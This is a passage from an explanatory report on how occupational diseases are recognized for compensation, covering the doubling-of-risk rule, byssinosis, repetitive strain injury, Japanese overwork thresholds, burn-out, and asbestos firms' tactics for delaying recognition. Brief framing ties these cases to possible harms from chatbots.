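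A proven carcinogen can therefore fail the doubling test. IARC concluded in 2012 that asbestos causes cancer of the larynx, and the Council accepts the association. But the pooled relative risks the Council reviewed in 2008, as listed by Watterson and O'Neill, ranged from 1.37 to 1.57. At those levels asbestos would account for 27 to 36 percent of cases among exposed workers, and the Council has twice declined to recommend listing the disease.

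### Presumption

Once a disease is on the list, a claimant normally has to show only that she has it and that she did the listed work, because the work is presumed to have caused the disease. The Council has in effect already settled causation for everyone in that job.

The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Presumption that a disease is due to the nature of employment* (2014) gives the reasons for this arrangement. Evidence about an individual's exposure decades ago is slow and expensive to collect, and some claimants are much better placed to collect it than others. According to the Council, more than 95 percent of the scheme's money reaches claimants, compared with 40 to 60 percent in civil proceedings. In 2014 the presumption covered 49 of the 71 listed diseases, which accounted for over 90 percent of claims.

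Presumption also benefits some people whose work did not make them ill. At a relative risk of 3, one sick worker in three would have had the disease anyway, and that worker receives benefit along with the other two. The listing of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in coal miners applies whether or not the claimant smoked.

The standard rule originally presumed that a job had caused a disease only if the disease developed while the person was still in the job or within a month of leaving. That made sense for anthrax or lead poisoning but was plainly wrong for mesothelioma, which develops slowly. In 2014 the Council recommended that for several cancers and other slow diseases the presumption should apply however long after the job the disease began. Officials already seemed to be handling mesothelioma claims that way, despite the wording of the regulation.

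### Harms worth preventing but not compensating

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, attributes many more diseases to work than the benefit scheme does. O'Neill's *In the courts, it is relatively easy to evade work cancer justice* (2015) reports that the regulator recognized 21 occupational causes of lung cancer, while the benefit scheme recognized eight. For bladder cancer, the regulator recognized eight causes and the scheme two.

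The Council uses shift work to explain how both lists can be reasonable. Suppose shift work raises the risk of heart disease by 20 percent, as some studies have found and others have not. The relative risk is then 1.2, so only one in six shift workers with heart disease would have it because of their shifts.

Heart disease is common, though, and so is shift work. If a million people work shifts and 100,000 of them would develop heart disease anyway, a 20 percent increase adds another 20,000 cases. A regulator has good reason to prevent these cases and does not need to know who would have had them. A benefit official would have 120,000 sick people and no way to tell which 20,000 were made ill by their shifts. If the scheme paid them all, five payments in six would go to people who would have developed heart disease anyway.

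The doubling test measures how sure an official can be that work caused a particular claimant's disease, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an exposure does. A rare cancer that is five times as common in a trade of a few hundred people passes easily, even if it kills only one worker in a decade. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2025) record that members decided in October not to pursue a review of shift work, because it would take a huge effort and might not lead to a listing.

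### Australia's lower threshold

Australia has no doubling rule. Its states and territories have their own lists of "deemed diseases", for which a link to work is presumed. In *Deemed Diseases in Australia* (2015), the epidemiologist Tim Driscoll drew up a model list for them to adopt. He required only strong evidence that the true relative risk was above 1, meaning that the exposure could cause the disease. For cancers he looked for an IARC Group 1 classification, and for other diseases a good systematic review or several good studies.

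Driscoll called a relative-risk cut-off of 2 arbitrary. Any study's relative risk is an average over workers with different exposures, so the risk for a particular worker may be well above or below it. The average is also only an estimate, so a reported 2.3 may be compatible with a true value of 1.7, and a reported 1.8 with a true value of 2.4.

The Australian test is stricter than this suggests. Driscoll also required clear diagnostic criteria and that work account for a considerable proportion of cases, either in the whole population or in some identifiable group. This last condition is similar to requiring a minimum attributable share, but it sets no numerical threshold. In his example, asbestos might account for only 2 percent of lung cancers in the whole community but 70 percent of those among asbestos workers. The second figure matters more because a claimant has to show that she was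 exposed.

Driscoll, Wagstaffe and Pearce (2011), in *Developing a List of Compensable Occupational Diseases*, point out that such lists can serve two purposes. A list may recognize that work *can* cause a disease, so that a claim is possible, or identify diseases that work *probably* caused, so that officials can presume the cause. A relative risk just above 1 is enough for the first purpose but only weakly supports the second, which is presumably why Driscoll added his condition about the proportion of cases.

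Australian law can also require a weaker link between the work and the disease. Under the Australian Government's *Seafarers Rehabilitation and Compensation (Specified Diseases and Employment) Instrument 2021* (2021), an employer who disputes a claim for a listed disease must show that the job probably did not contribute to it "to a material degree". A seafarer can therefore succeed even if work was only one of several causes.

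The difference in thresholds affects claims. OHS Reps' *Deemed diseases list updated* reports that Australia added mesothelioma and bladder cancer in firefighters to the model list after a further review by Driscoll. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *IIAC annual report* (2025) says that when a British firefighter asked about bladder cancer, the Council replied that there appeared to be an association but that the risk fell short of the required level.

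With COVID-19 the positions were reversed. Australia took it off its list because people had become more likely to catch it in the community than at work. In November 2024 the Council recommended listing five serious complications of COVID-19 in transport workers who deal with the public. Data on their infections were sparse, so the Council used death records to infer that their risk had probably more than doubled. By October 2025 the government had not accepted the Council's COVID-19 recommendations.

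### Objections to the doubling rule

Writing in *Hazards*, a safety magazine close to the trade unions, Watterson and O'Neill argue that the doubling rule keeps real occupational cancers off the list. The regulator estimated almost 13,600 new cases of occupational cancer a year, while the benefit scheme compensated 2,600 people in 2012, only about 90 of them for cancers unrelated to asbestos.

The doubling rule explains only part of this gap. Lung cancer from silica dust is on the list, but by Watterson and O'Neill's own figures only about 30 people a year received benefit for it, out of an estimated 907 cases. The rest must be due to narrow job descriptions or to people not claiming. Their most prominent example, about 2,000 breast cancers a year in women who work shifts, is also open to question, because IARC classes night work only as a probable cause. Even so, Denmark was paying such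 claims by 2009.

Their case is stronger for lung cancer in coke workers, the omission that Doll had noted in 1975. American studies from the 1970s put the relative risk above 3, but when the Council considered the disease in 1986, neither of the two British studies showed a doubling, and it declined to list it. A follow-up of one of those studies, published in 1991, found a doubled risk for some workers, but the Council did not recommend listing the disease until 2011.

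The epidemiologists Richard Clapp and David Ozonoff, whom Watterson and O'Neill quote, object that an average can hide workers at much higher risk. Imagine 1,000 heavily exposed workers with 25 cases and 1,000 barely exposed workers with 10, which is the normal rate. A study that combines them finds a relative risk of 1.75, so the whole group fails the test, although the heavily exposed workers alone would pass at 2.5. The Council can avoid this error by listing a disease only above a certain exposure, if the studies recorded exposure well enough. The studies of asbestos and ovarian cancer had not. The Council accepted that very high exposure might more than double the risk, but it could not define "severe" exposure and recommended no listing.

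In the late 1980s, Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the attributable share counts only the extra cases, so it leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure. In the job with 15 cases per 1,000, 10 would have occurred without the exposure. If work made three of those 10 people ill at 55 instead of 65, it played a part in 8 of the 15 cases, or 53 percent, even though the relative risk is 1.5 and the attributable share is 33 percent.

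Among the exposed people who fall ill, let *a* be the number who would otherwise have stayed well, *b* the number who would have fallen ill later, and *c* the number whose illness the exposure did not affect. The probability that the exposure played a part is (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*). The attributable share is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*), so it understates this probability whenever *b* is above zero. Counting cases cannot separate *b* from *c*, because both look like cases that would have happened anyway. With 15 cases among exposed people against 10 expected without the exposure, the true probability could lie anywhere between one third and certainty.

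Greenland returned to the subject in a 1999 paper, calling the doubling requirement "a methodologic error that has become a social problem". He added that work may become the more likely cause at a dose well below the one that doubles the risk.

This objection is sound, but it does not supply a better number. Researchers seldom know enough about how the disease develops in the body to estimate *b*. Studies that compare people of the same age detect some of the early cases, but not reliably all of them. Courts or lawmakers would also have to decide whether a disease that arrives a month early counts as caused by work. The proof does establish that the doubling test works in only one direction. If the exposure never protects anyone, a relative risk above 2 shows that work probably played a part, but a relative risk below 2 does not rule that out.

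English courts have also used the doubling test. In 2012 the High Court ruled on eight test claims, brought on behalf of 183 workers, against the owners of the Phurnacite plant in Wales, which made smokeless fuel. The workers wanted the judge to ask whether the dust and fumes had materially contributed to the risk of cancer, but she applied the doubling test instead. O'Neill reports that she accepted the link with lung cancer but not with bladder cancer, and that four of the eight claimants received nothing.

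Keith Palmer, the Council's chair in 2014, defended the rule at a public meeting. He acknowledged that some countries pay for any accepted excess risk on a sliding scale and others ask experts to judge each case. But he said that when a case caused by work looks exactly like any other, an expert's opinion may have no scientific basis. He considered the rule a reasonable way to apply a test the law already recognizes.

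Palmer was right about the experts, but his argument does not rule out a sliding scale. Paying each of the 15 workers in the example a third of the full benefit would cost as much as fully compensating the five extra cases. No one would receive the right amount, but those five workers receive nothing under the present rule.

### The debate and decisions of 2025 and 2026

Council members now disagree about the doubling rule. At the October 2025 meeting, they noted that the Council could relax the rule without new legislation, because the Council had adopted it and the Act does not mention it. One member felt that the Council had at times demanded something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Others wanted to keep the standard high, because an accepted recommendation becomes law and reversing it would hurt claimants. They also worried that poor papers could distort the figures. In January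 2026, a member pointed out that the Council may proceed with a topic even without evidence of a doubling.

Some members are also looking abroad. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *IIAC Meeting Minutes of the Hybrid meeting on Thursday 16 April 2026* (2026) describe a new Dutch scheme that pays a lump sum when a link between a substance at work and a disease is "sufficiently plausible". It makes allowance for uncertainty about how risk rises with exposure. Scotland is planning its own benefit for work injuries, and the Scottish Government's *Employment Injury Assistance Steering Group minutes* (2025) show its advisers discussing an alternative to doubling too. As of April 2026 the Council had not replaced the rule, and its recent decisions still largely follow it:

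| Meeting or publication | Disease and work | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Motor neurone disease in professional sport | No listing recommended | Evidence stronger than in 2016 but still inconsistent |
| January 2026 | Lung cancer and chromium | Taken forward | At least a doubled risk in some groups |
| January 2026 | Cancer of the oesophagus and asbestos | Not taken forward | No apparent doubling in recent studies |
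| January 2026 | Post-traumatic stress disorder in prison officers | Preliminary look at the evidence | Serious and diagnosable, but evidence may be insufficient |
| April 2026 | Parkinson's disease in professional sport | Review presented, no recommendation yet | Only weak evidence of a link |

The motor neurone decision comes from the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Motor neurone disease in professional sportspeople* (2025). The Council's review of Parkinson's disease found only 13 usable publications, six of them high quality. Several studies showed a raised risk among former players, but a Swedish study of footballers found a lower risk than in the general population. That may be because professional athletes start out healthier than other people, which would make the general population the wrong comparison.

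Chromium has the strongest figures of the five, but the long delay between exposure and disease is a problem here too. The doubled risk appeared in jobs that may no longer exist, and today's electroplaters probably breathe much less chromium than the men in those studies. The Council now has to find out whether the risk is still doubled at present levels, although any cancers caused by present exposure may not appear for decades.

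The British scheme already pays some claims for post-traumatic stress disorder as accidents, which works for a paramedic who can trace the illness to a single incident. But a prison officer may become ill after years of threats and violence. In January 2026 members were still discussing when the disorder counts as the result of an accident and when as a disease caused by long exposure.

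## How were conditions recognized that had no clear test and many possible causes?

The doubling test works only if doctors can tell who has the disease. Some conditions have no identifying X-ray sign, blood test or post-mortem finding, and their symptoms are common among unexposed people. Officials have recognized several such conditions anyway. These cases are a better guide than asbestosis to the suspected harms from chatbots, which would appear mainly in what people report and how they behave.

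### Byssinosis

The early symptoms of byssinosis, a lung disease of cotton workers, follow the working week. The worker's chest tightens on Monday after a weekend away from the dust, and by Tuesday he can breathe more easily. Over the years the tightness spreads to other days and finally becomes permanent. *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1974), a review by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace health, describes a British inquiry from 1908. An investigator named Collis examined 126 men who cleaned and ground carding machines in Blackburn, Lancashire, and found asthma-like trouble in about 74 percent. The 33 unaffected men had done the work for an average of 8.8 years, compared with 14.6 years for the whole group.

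No examination could confirm byssinosis. A British government committee concluded in 1931 that card-room workers' lungs looked the same as those of anyone else with bronchitis, on X-rays and after death. Nearly sixty years later, Rooke (1989), in *The History of Byssinosis*, still described a disease with no known diagnostic feature except its symptoms. The one distinctive symptom has faded by the time a worker is too ill to work, which is when he most needs it as evidence. He is then breathless every day, as a heavy smoker with bronchitis might be.

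The figures for the trade as a whole were much clearer. In 1921–23 the men who cleaned the carding machines died of bronchitis at more than five and a half times the standard rate. The usual formula gives an attributable share of about 82 percent, which would easily pass the doubling test. But officials wanted a doctor to say whether dust had made a particular man ill, and no doctor could. In statistics published in 1938 the excess itself seemed to have disappeared. According to NIOSH, two researchers later traced this to a change in the coding of death certificates, which had reclassified many of the deaths as heart and kidney disease.

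Britain settled the matter with a rule of thumb. Hansard's *Workmen's Compensation and Benefit*, the official record of a 1940 House of Commons debate, describes how a committee under Sir David Ross had arrived at it two years earlier. The committee decided that if a man was totally incapacitated after at least 20 years in the dustiest rooms, his work history and symptoms were enough to treat the illness as occupational. Employers had argued that ventilation had solved the problem, since men under 30 did not have the disease. But the disease took years to appear, so its absence in younger men did not show that ventilation had worked, and researchers found that the finest particles were getting through the ventilation machinery.

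The Home Office's *Byssinosis (Workmen's Compensation) Scheme, 1941* turned the committee's rule into law. It covered men who had worked for 20 years in cotton rooms, blowing rooms or card rooms, had been in the job within the previous twelve months, and were totally and permanently unable to work. This excluded men disabled after 19 years and men who could still do light work. One member of parliament hinted that the 20-year requirement came from hard bargaining between employers and unions, but the minister said the reason was purely medical. Even on his account, the requirement reflected the years of exposure officials needed to feel sure of the cause, rather than how long the dust took to do harm.

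Bowden and Tweedale (2003), in *Poisoned by the Fluff*, found that compensation did not reach all affected workers until the early 1970s, and they blame the government's reluctance to add costs to a declining industry. Hansard (1975) records 3,210 people on benefit in September 1973, while the textile workers' union thought there might be more than 10,000 sufferers and widows. James Lamond, an MP from Oldham, had received over 150 letters about the disease, many from women, whom the 1941 scheme had excluded.

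Freemark (1977) recounts in *Brown Lung Blues* that industry spokesmen in the United States denied that byssinosis was important or even that it existed. A 1933 Public Health Service study gave them official support by concluding that the dust in American mills was too thin to harm anyone. *The Cotton Dust Papers*, a history of the American dispute, finds three occasions between the 1930s and the 1960s when evidence pointed to the disease and nobody acted on it. American authorities accepted byssinosis as a distinct occupational disease only in the early 1960s, about twenty years after Britain began compensating workers for it.

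Workers were not always told they had byssinosis, even after the disease was accepted in principle. In 1971 Burlington Industries, a large textile company that studied byssinosis more closely than its competitors, surveyed 10,133 employees and found the disease in 4.5 percent of them. An article in Southern Exposure, a magazine sympathetic to the workers, describes one of these employees, Linnie Mae Bass. That year the company's medical director signed a document stating that she had irreversible byssinosis. He told her that her breathing was abnormally low and that there was "some question of the dust", but did not name the disease. He later testified that he left that diagnosis to outside consultants. She worked until 1975, and over those four years her breathing capacity fell from 51 to 41 percent of normal.

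Bass became a local president of the Brown Lung Association, an organization of mostly retired mill workers. SNAC's *Brown Lung Association*, an archive guide, traces it to a small grant that an organizer, Mike Szpak, received in October 1974. The association ran breathing clinics, filed compensation claims and lobbied. Freemark, who belonged to a group of health workers that helped with the clinics, reports that they saw about 280 people and identified 120 cases, only two of which a doctor had previously diagnosed. People with breathing problems were the most likely to attend, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the disease was, but they show how rarely local doctors recognized it.

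Ellis (1981), in *The Brown Lung Battle*, counts 913 compensation claims for brown lung in North Carolina during the 1970s and 684 in 1980 alone. Employers or their insurers disputed more than half, compared with 2 to 4 percent of all compensation claims.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, needed to predict how a given level of dust would affect a group of workers, not decide which of them had the disease. Studies of mills had found that the share of workers with symptoms rose in a straight line with the amount of fine dust. About 25 percent of yarn workers would have at least mild byssinosis at 500 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit the industry proposed, and 13 percent at 200. In 1978, after hearings at which some fifty members of the Brown Lung Association appeared, OSHA chose 200 for yarn making and higher limits elsewhere.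 The union had asked for 100, but OSHA judged that the industry lacked the technical means to meet that limit, so it knowingly accepted that about one yarn worker in eight would still be affected. The manufacturers sued, arguing that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the costs. Justice Brennan (1981), writing for a majority of the Supreme Court in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, rejected that argument.

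The same evidence helped Elsie Morrison much less. She had worked for Burlington for 27 years, had smoked, and could no longer work at all. North Carolina's compensation commission decided that cotton dust accounted for 55 percent of her disability and awarded her $43.90 a week for 300 weeks for that part. The North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the award in *Morrison v. Burlington Industries* (1981), four months after the federal ruling. The 55 percent figure was based on medical opinion, since no test could separate the effects of dust from those of tobacco. The commission's chairman said that more than 90 percent of byssinosis claimants also had some other illness, so employers could argue in nearly every case that dust had caused only part of the disability.

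The dust limit worked better than the compensation system. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000) estimates that 12 percent of cotton textile workers had byssinosis just before the 1978 limit and 0.68 percent two decades later. OSHA was judging its own rule, and surveys of current workers miss those who left because they were ill. But sick workers were leaving before 1978 too, so their absence can hardly explain such a large fall. Compliance cost $153 million in 1977 dollars, less than the $550 million OSHA had predicted, because mills bought faster, cleaner machines instead of adding ventilation to old ones. Doctors still have no specific test for byssinosis. *Byssinosis and lung health among cotton textile workers* (Nafees, Muneer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 2,031 mill workers in Karachi, identified the disease by asking about chest tightness, and one of its definitions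 also used a breathing test.

### Repetitive strain injury in Australia

In the early 1980s, thousands of Australian workers, many of them women who used keyboards, began to report lasting pain in their hands, arms and necks. Some had a condition that a doctor could confirm, such as an inflamed tendon or a trapped nerve at the wrist. Many had only pain, tenderness and weakness. The name "repetition strain injury", which a national health council had used in a 1982 guide, already implied that repetition was the cause. Compensation schemes accepted many claims on the basis of a doctor's certificate.

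The best figures come from Telecom Australia, the national telephone company. Bruce Hocking, one of its doctors, counted nearly 4,000 reports of repetition strain injury between 1981 and 1985 in a workforce of about 90,000. Reports peaked in late 1984 and then fell. There were about 343 reports per 1,000 telephonists over the whole period but only 34 per 1,000 telegraphists, although the telegraphists made many more keystrokes.

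Sceptics such as the psychiatrist Yolande Lucire took this as evidence of social contagion. They argued that unions, journalists and doctors had taught people to regard ordinary aches as signs of injury, and that the compensation system then gave them reasons to remain patients. In Hocking's figures, workers who typed more had lower rates of reported injury, the opposite of what would be expected if typing were the cause. Other countries had installed similar keyboards without a comparable wave of claims at the time, and claims in Australia fell within a few years although the keyboards remained in use.

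Those who thought the injury was physical replied that keystrokes were a poor measure of exposure. Word processors had removed the small pauses for changing paper or returning the carriage, and people now sat for hours in one position at furniture made for other work. Telegraphists were trained typists, and those whose arms could not stand the job had perhaps already left. In 1988 Xenia Dennett and Hunter Fry reported changes in the hand muscle of 29 women with the condition, compared with eight healthy volunteers. The comparison group was small, and pain may have changed how the women used their hands, which could itself have affected the muscle. Other doctors proposed that the nervous system had become oversensitive, so that the pain was real and persisted without tissue damage.

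The courts did not resolve this. In 1987 a jury in Victoria rejected a claim against the Commonwealth by Cooper, a government employee. The case was widely publicized and probably discouraged other claimants, but a jury gives no reasons and its verdict binds only the parties. By then the physicians' professional college had objected to the word "injury", and the national safety commission had adopted "occupational overuse syndrome" instead. Workers could still claim for arm pain under the compensation schemes, though they met more suspicion.

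Both readings are probably partly right. Typing speed alone cannot explain a tenfold difference between two groups of keyboard workers, and being told that an ache is an injury can make a person rest the arm, worry about it and recover more slowly. But claims would also surge if people had been in pain for years and had just learned that they could report it. The fall in claims is equally ambiguous, because employers were buying better furniture and introducing breaks while claimants were meeting more disbelief. Hocking's counts of reports cannot distinguish new pain from pain that people had only begun to mention.

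### Death and mental illness from overwork in Japan

Strokes and heart attacks are common, and nothing in a blocked artery shows that its owner worked too much. Japan's labour ministry had long looked for an unusual event or an exceptional workload shortly before the collapse, which suited accidents better than exhaustion. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for a company driver who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, and took account of fatigue that had built up over many months. The ministry rewrote its criteria the next year and set thresholds in hours of overtime, meaning work beyond 40 hours a week. In 2011 it did the same for mental illness:

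| Condition | Overtime before onset | How officials treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke or heart disease | Over 100 hours in the last month | Strong link to work |
| Stroke or heart disease | Over 80 hours a month, averaged over two to six months | Strong link to work |
| Stroke or heart disease | 45 hours a month or less | Weak link to work |
| Mental illness | 160 hours or more in the last month | Severe enough on its own |
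| Mental illness | About 120 hours a month for two months running, or 100 for three | Normally counts as severe stress |

The ministry's experts based the figures for stroke and heart disease on studies linking these diseases to short sleep, and worked out how much sleep a typical working day left. Four hours of overtime a day, or about 80 a month, left roughly six hours of sleep, and five hours of overtime left about five. Officials could then count hours of overtime in place of fatigue, which they could not measure. Recognized cases of stroke and heart disease rose from 85 in fiscal year 2000 to 317 in 2002. The increase reflects the new rule much more than any change in people's health.

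Most of these cases would probably have failed the British test. A joint review by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the ILO in 2021 estimated that people working 55 hours or more a week had 1.35 times the risk of stroke and 1.17 times the risk of heart disease. At those levels, long hours would account for about 26 percent of the strokes and 15 percent of the heart disease among them. Fifty-five hours a week is about 65 hours of overtime a month, so the risk at Japan's thresholds may be higher, but the review gives no evidence that it reliably doubles. Japan chose to pay many people whose illness may have had other causes.

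The system came to cover mental illness largely because of the case of Ichiro Oshima, a 24-year-old employee of the advertising company Dentsu who killed himself in 1991 after months of extreme hours. His parents sued. The ministry issued its first guidelines on work-related mental illness in 1999, and the Supreme Court held Dentsu liable in 2000. Officials also rate events such as bullying or a serious mistake at work as weak, moderate or severe. They ask how a typical colleague in the same position would have taken the event, so that a claim depends less on how sensitive the claimant was.

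The thresholds have weaknesses. Much overtime in Japan is unpaid and unrecorded, and families have had to reconstruct it from computer logs and phone messages. A person who collapses after averaging 75 hours of overtime a month may be as exhausted as one who averaged 81. In 2021 the ministry kept the thresholds but told officials to recognize cases just below them if the work was also irregular or left too little rest between shifts. In 2023 it added abuse by customers to its list of stressful events. Officials recognized 1,055 cases of mental illness in fiscal year 2024, compared with 241 of stroke and heart disease.

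A reform passed in 2018 also used these numbers to cap overtime. Even in busy periods, overtime had to stay under 100 hours in any month and average no more than 80 over two to six months. Bereaved families objected that Parliament had legalized overtime right up to the level at which the state presumes that work can kill people.

### Gaming disorder and burn-out in ICD-11

In May 2019, the WHO's member states adopted ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its disease classification, which includes gaming disorder. The diagnosis applies when a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm. This pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least twelve months. The diagnosis has no threshold of hours, so a student who plays for six hours a day and is otherwise well does not have the disorder.

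Twenty-six researchers, led by the games scholar Espen Aarseth, asked the WHO to drop its proposal to make gaming disorder a diagnosis. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria were borrowed from gambling and drug addiction, and that heavy gaming might be a way of coping with depression or anxiety. They also feared that a diagnosis would stigmatize millions of healthy players. The American Psychiatric Association had been more cautious in 2013, when it listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Supporters of the diagnosis, many of them clinicians, replied that patients were already coming for treatment and that health services seldom pay to treat a problem that has no diagnostic code.

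Requiring serious impairment addresses much of the worry about healthy players. It does not resolve the objection about depression, because a doctor can establish that a boy has stopped going to school and plays all night without knowing whether the depression or the gaming came first. The WHO relied on clinical experience and expert agreement to conclude that some people need help, but it left the question of cause largely open.

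The WHO named a cause for burn-out but did not classify it as a disease. ICD-11 defines burn-out as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of achieving less. It lists burn-out as an "occupational phenomenon" in a chapter on factors that influence health. When newspapers reported in 2019 that the WHO had made burn-out a disease, the organization corrected them within days.

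Measurement was a large part of the difficulty. In 2018 Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of burn-out among doctors and found at least 142 definitions and prevalence estimates ranging from 0 to 80.5 percent. Many researchers also doubt that severe burn-out differs from depression. Under the WHO's entry, a doctor can record burn-out as a reason for a visit, but the entry does not by itself entitle anyone to treatment or sick pay. It also applies only to work, so a woman worn out by caring for a disabled child does not have burn-out as the WHO defines it. Sweden has gone further. Since 2005 it has had a diagnosis of exhaustion disorder, which can result from any kind of stress.

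### What the five cases share

None of these disputes ended with a test that could identify both the condition and its cause in one person. When officials did offer money or treatment for a condition, they relied on criteria they could check instead, such as 20 years of work in a card room or 80 hours of overtime a month. Each criterion excluded some people who were just as ill, and most later revisions were meant to include them.

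A doctor can confirm a stroke or a heart attack without relying on the patient's account. Diagnosing the other conditions depends heavily on what patients say, so reported cases were likely to rise once a condition had a name. Such a rise does not by itself show whether the condition is real. Cotton workers' accounts became hard to dismiss because researchers measured the dust separately and found that complaints rose and fell with it. Australian researchers had no comparable measure of keyboard strain. They tried counting keystrokes, but complaints were more common among workers who made fewer of them.

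## How did industries delay recognition, and is the same happening with AI?

The American cotton industry simply denied byssinosis, and the denial failed once researchers measured the dust. Other industries delayed recognition by methods that were harder to counter. Historians know about these methods mainly because lawsuits forced companies to hand over their files. Turner & Newall, which owned the Rochdale asbestos factory, lost control of its archive in the mid-1990s, when Chase Manhattan Bank sued it in New York. Lawyers look for damaging papers, so such an archive is not a fair sample of everything a company did, but it preserves what managers wrote when they expected only colleagues to read it.

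### Controlling the records

Nobody could work out the cancer rate at Turner & Newall's asbestos factory in Rochdale without the company's lists of who had worked there, in which jobs and for how long. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) traces how the company used its control of those records over some thirty years.

Turner & Newall asked Richard Doll in 1953 to assess lung cancer among its workers, disliked his findings and tried to stop him publishing them. He published them in 1955, but he had revised his drafts to suggest that the 1931 dust rules had removed the danger. Some critics think the company pressed him to make that change. Outsiders learned of the attempted suppression only about thirty years later, when a consultant, Barry Castleman, began to piece it together. Doll had not helped them, and he stated in one affidavit that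 the company had always given him cooperation and assistance.

The 1955 paper brought little bad publicity, and the company invited Doll back. His next study produced the 1964 claim that the hazards might be gone. The company preferred that claim to the warning in the same sentence that nobody could yet say so with confidence. In 1965 the company's medical officer, Bill Kerns, resigned, appalled by the dust and by the company's refusal to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. In 1971 another company doctor told the American physician Irving Selikoff that the published studies had left out several cases of mesothelioma at Rochdale.

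By the 1970s, Doll and a younger statistician, Julian Peto, had explicitly agreed to publish nothing from the factory without the company's approval. They found excess lung cancer even among people who had worked there only after 1933, under the new rules. Peto presented this at an American conference in 1976, and the *Sunday Times* reported it. When the company hinted that it might end the study, Doll apologized and promised that it would not happen again.

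Peto then drafted an article for the *Lancet*. Managers asked him to delete, or label as speculation, a passage on how white asbestos fibres travel to the lining of the lung, where mesothelioma starts. He kept the passage but accepted some of their other changes. One manager advised against vetoing the article because a veto would do "more harm than good". The article appeared in 1978 and undermined the dust limit that Britain had relied on for nearly a decade, but Peto later said he had made his criticisms "far too obliquely".

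Tweedale is a severe critic of both men, and Peto has called Tweedale's work scientifically "very dubious indeed". But the letters are the company's own, and they show that it influenced what the papers said and when they appeared, though it never quite blocked one. Selikoff avoided this problem by taking his list of insulation workers from trade union records.

### Attacking critics

American manufacturers founded the Asbestos Information Association in 1970 and gave it a budget of almost $300,000 by the following year. Tweedale and McCulloch's *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* found that the association's plans included smearing Selikoff (the paper's word) and then starting to "tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers". Chrysotile is white asbestos, the kind most of the industry sold. A later article, *Shooting the messenger* (McCulloch and Tweedale, 2007), describes how opponents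 portrayed Selikoff as a media zealot with bogus medical qualifications.

Schachtman Law's *Selikoff and the Mystery of the Disappearing Testimony* (2010), a post by a lawyer who has defended companies in such cases, replies that executives planned most of these attacks but never carried them out. It also objects that the two historians treat everyone who disagreed with Selikoff as acting in bad faith. Neither side is neutral, since McCulloch had consulted for lawyers suing an asbestos company. The second objection is fair, because a statistician could doubt Selikoff's projections without being paid to, even though executives had planned to smear him.

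Critics in Britain had fewer resources. Alan Dalton, a socialist scientist, published *Asbestos Killer Dust* in 1979 and attacked doctors who worked with the industry. One of them, Robert Murray, sued him for libel, and the case bankrupted Dalton.

Nancy Tait, who campaigned for victims, collected histories from 27 mesothelioma patients in East London. None reported having worked for an asbestos manufacturer. In 1982 Turner & Newall complained about her to Doll and Peto. Peto replied in a private letter that her information was so selective that it was "worthless" for measuring risk, and within days the company passed his comments to the government.

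Julian Peto was right that 27 patients cannot yield a rate. But Tait's data, though weaker, covered plumbers, joiners and dockers, while the Oxford researchers were looking at a factory. Peto's brother Richard had projected 50,000 deaths from asbestos over thirty years, and Tait forecast nearer 75,000. In 1995 Julian Peto's new projections were at least three or four times higher than the 50,000. A quarter of the deaths he studied were among building and maintenance workers, such as the plumbers and joiners Tait had looked at.

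### Paying for research on other causes

After doctors linked mesothelioma to blue asbestos, research that kept the blame on that type was useful to companies. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, whose members mined white asbestos, had spent more than $2 million on research by 1972. The main recipient was a team at McGill University under J. Corbett McDonald, who denied that his institute was an industry initiative. According to Tweedale and McCulloch, the association's papers contradict him. The papers also show that the association privately accepted that the "three types of asbestos are in the same boat".

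Turner & Newall changed its account of the asbestos it had used to fit its argument. In the early 1960s it blamed blue asbestos for mesothelioma and denied that its products contained any. When Peto's research found mesothelioma at Rochdale, which used mainly white asbestos, the company began to find evidence that it had used small amounts of blue asbestos there.

The theory was useful because it was partly true. Blue asbestos is more strongly linked to mesothelioma than white, and the effects of each fibre were hard to separate because most workers had breathed a mixture. In 1976 a working group at IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, concluded that all forms caused both lung cancer and mesothelioma, but the dispute continued for decades. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that asbestos interests have spent many millions of dollars this century on articles exonerating white asbestos.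 Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, put current mining and use at about 1.3 million tons a year.

Smoking was an even better rival cause for the industry to point to, because it did kill more people. After the television film about Alice Jefferson in 1982, Doll went to Rochdale at Turner & Newall's request to reassure the workforce. He put the risk of dying from a working life in the factory at 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40. Someone who died that way would lose about ten years of life, so he divided that by 40 and told the workers that asbestos might shorten life by about three months. He added that they could do more for themselves by giving up cigarettes. The arithmetic was correct, but on his figures one worker in 40 would lose ten years and the rest would lose nothing. Averaging a harm over everyone exposed makes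 it look trivial when it falls heavily on a few people.

### Demanding certainty

"Doubt is our product," a cigarette executive once said, and David Michaels took the title of *Doubt is Their Product* (2008) from the remark. Michaels is an epidemiologist who ran OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, under President Obama. In his account, as summarized in the Center for American Progress' *Interview with David Michaels on Doubt Is Their Product*, tobacco companies gained decades by arguing that the studies linking smoking to cancer "weren't correct enough". They only had to keep the question open and did not have to show that cigarettes were safe.

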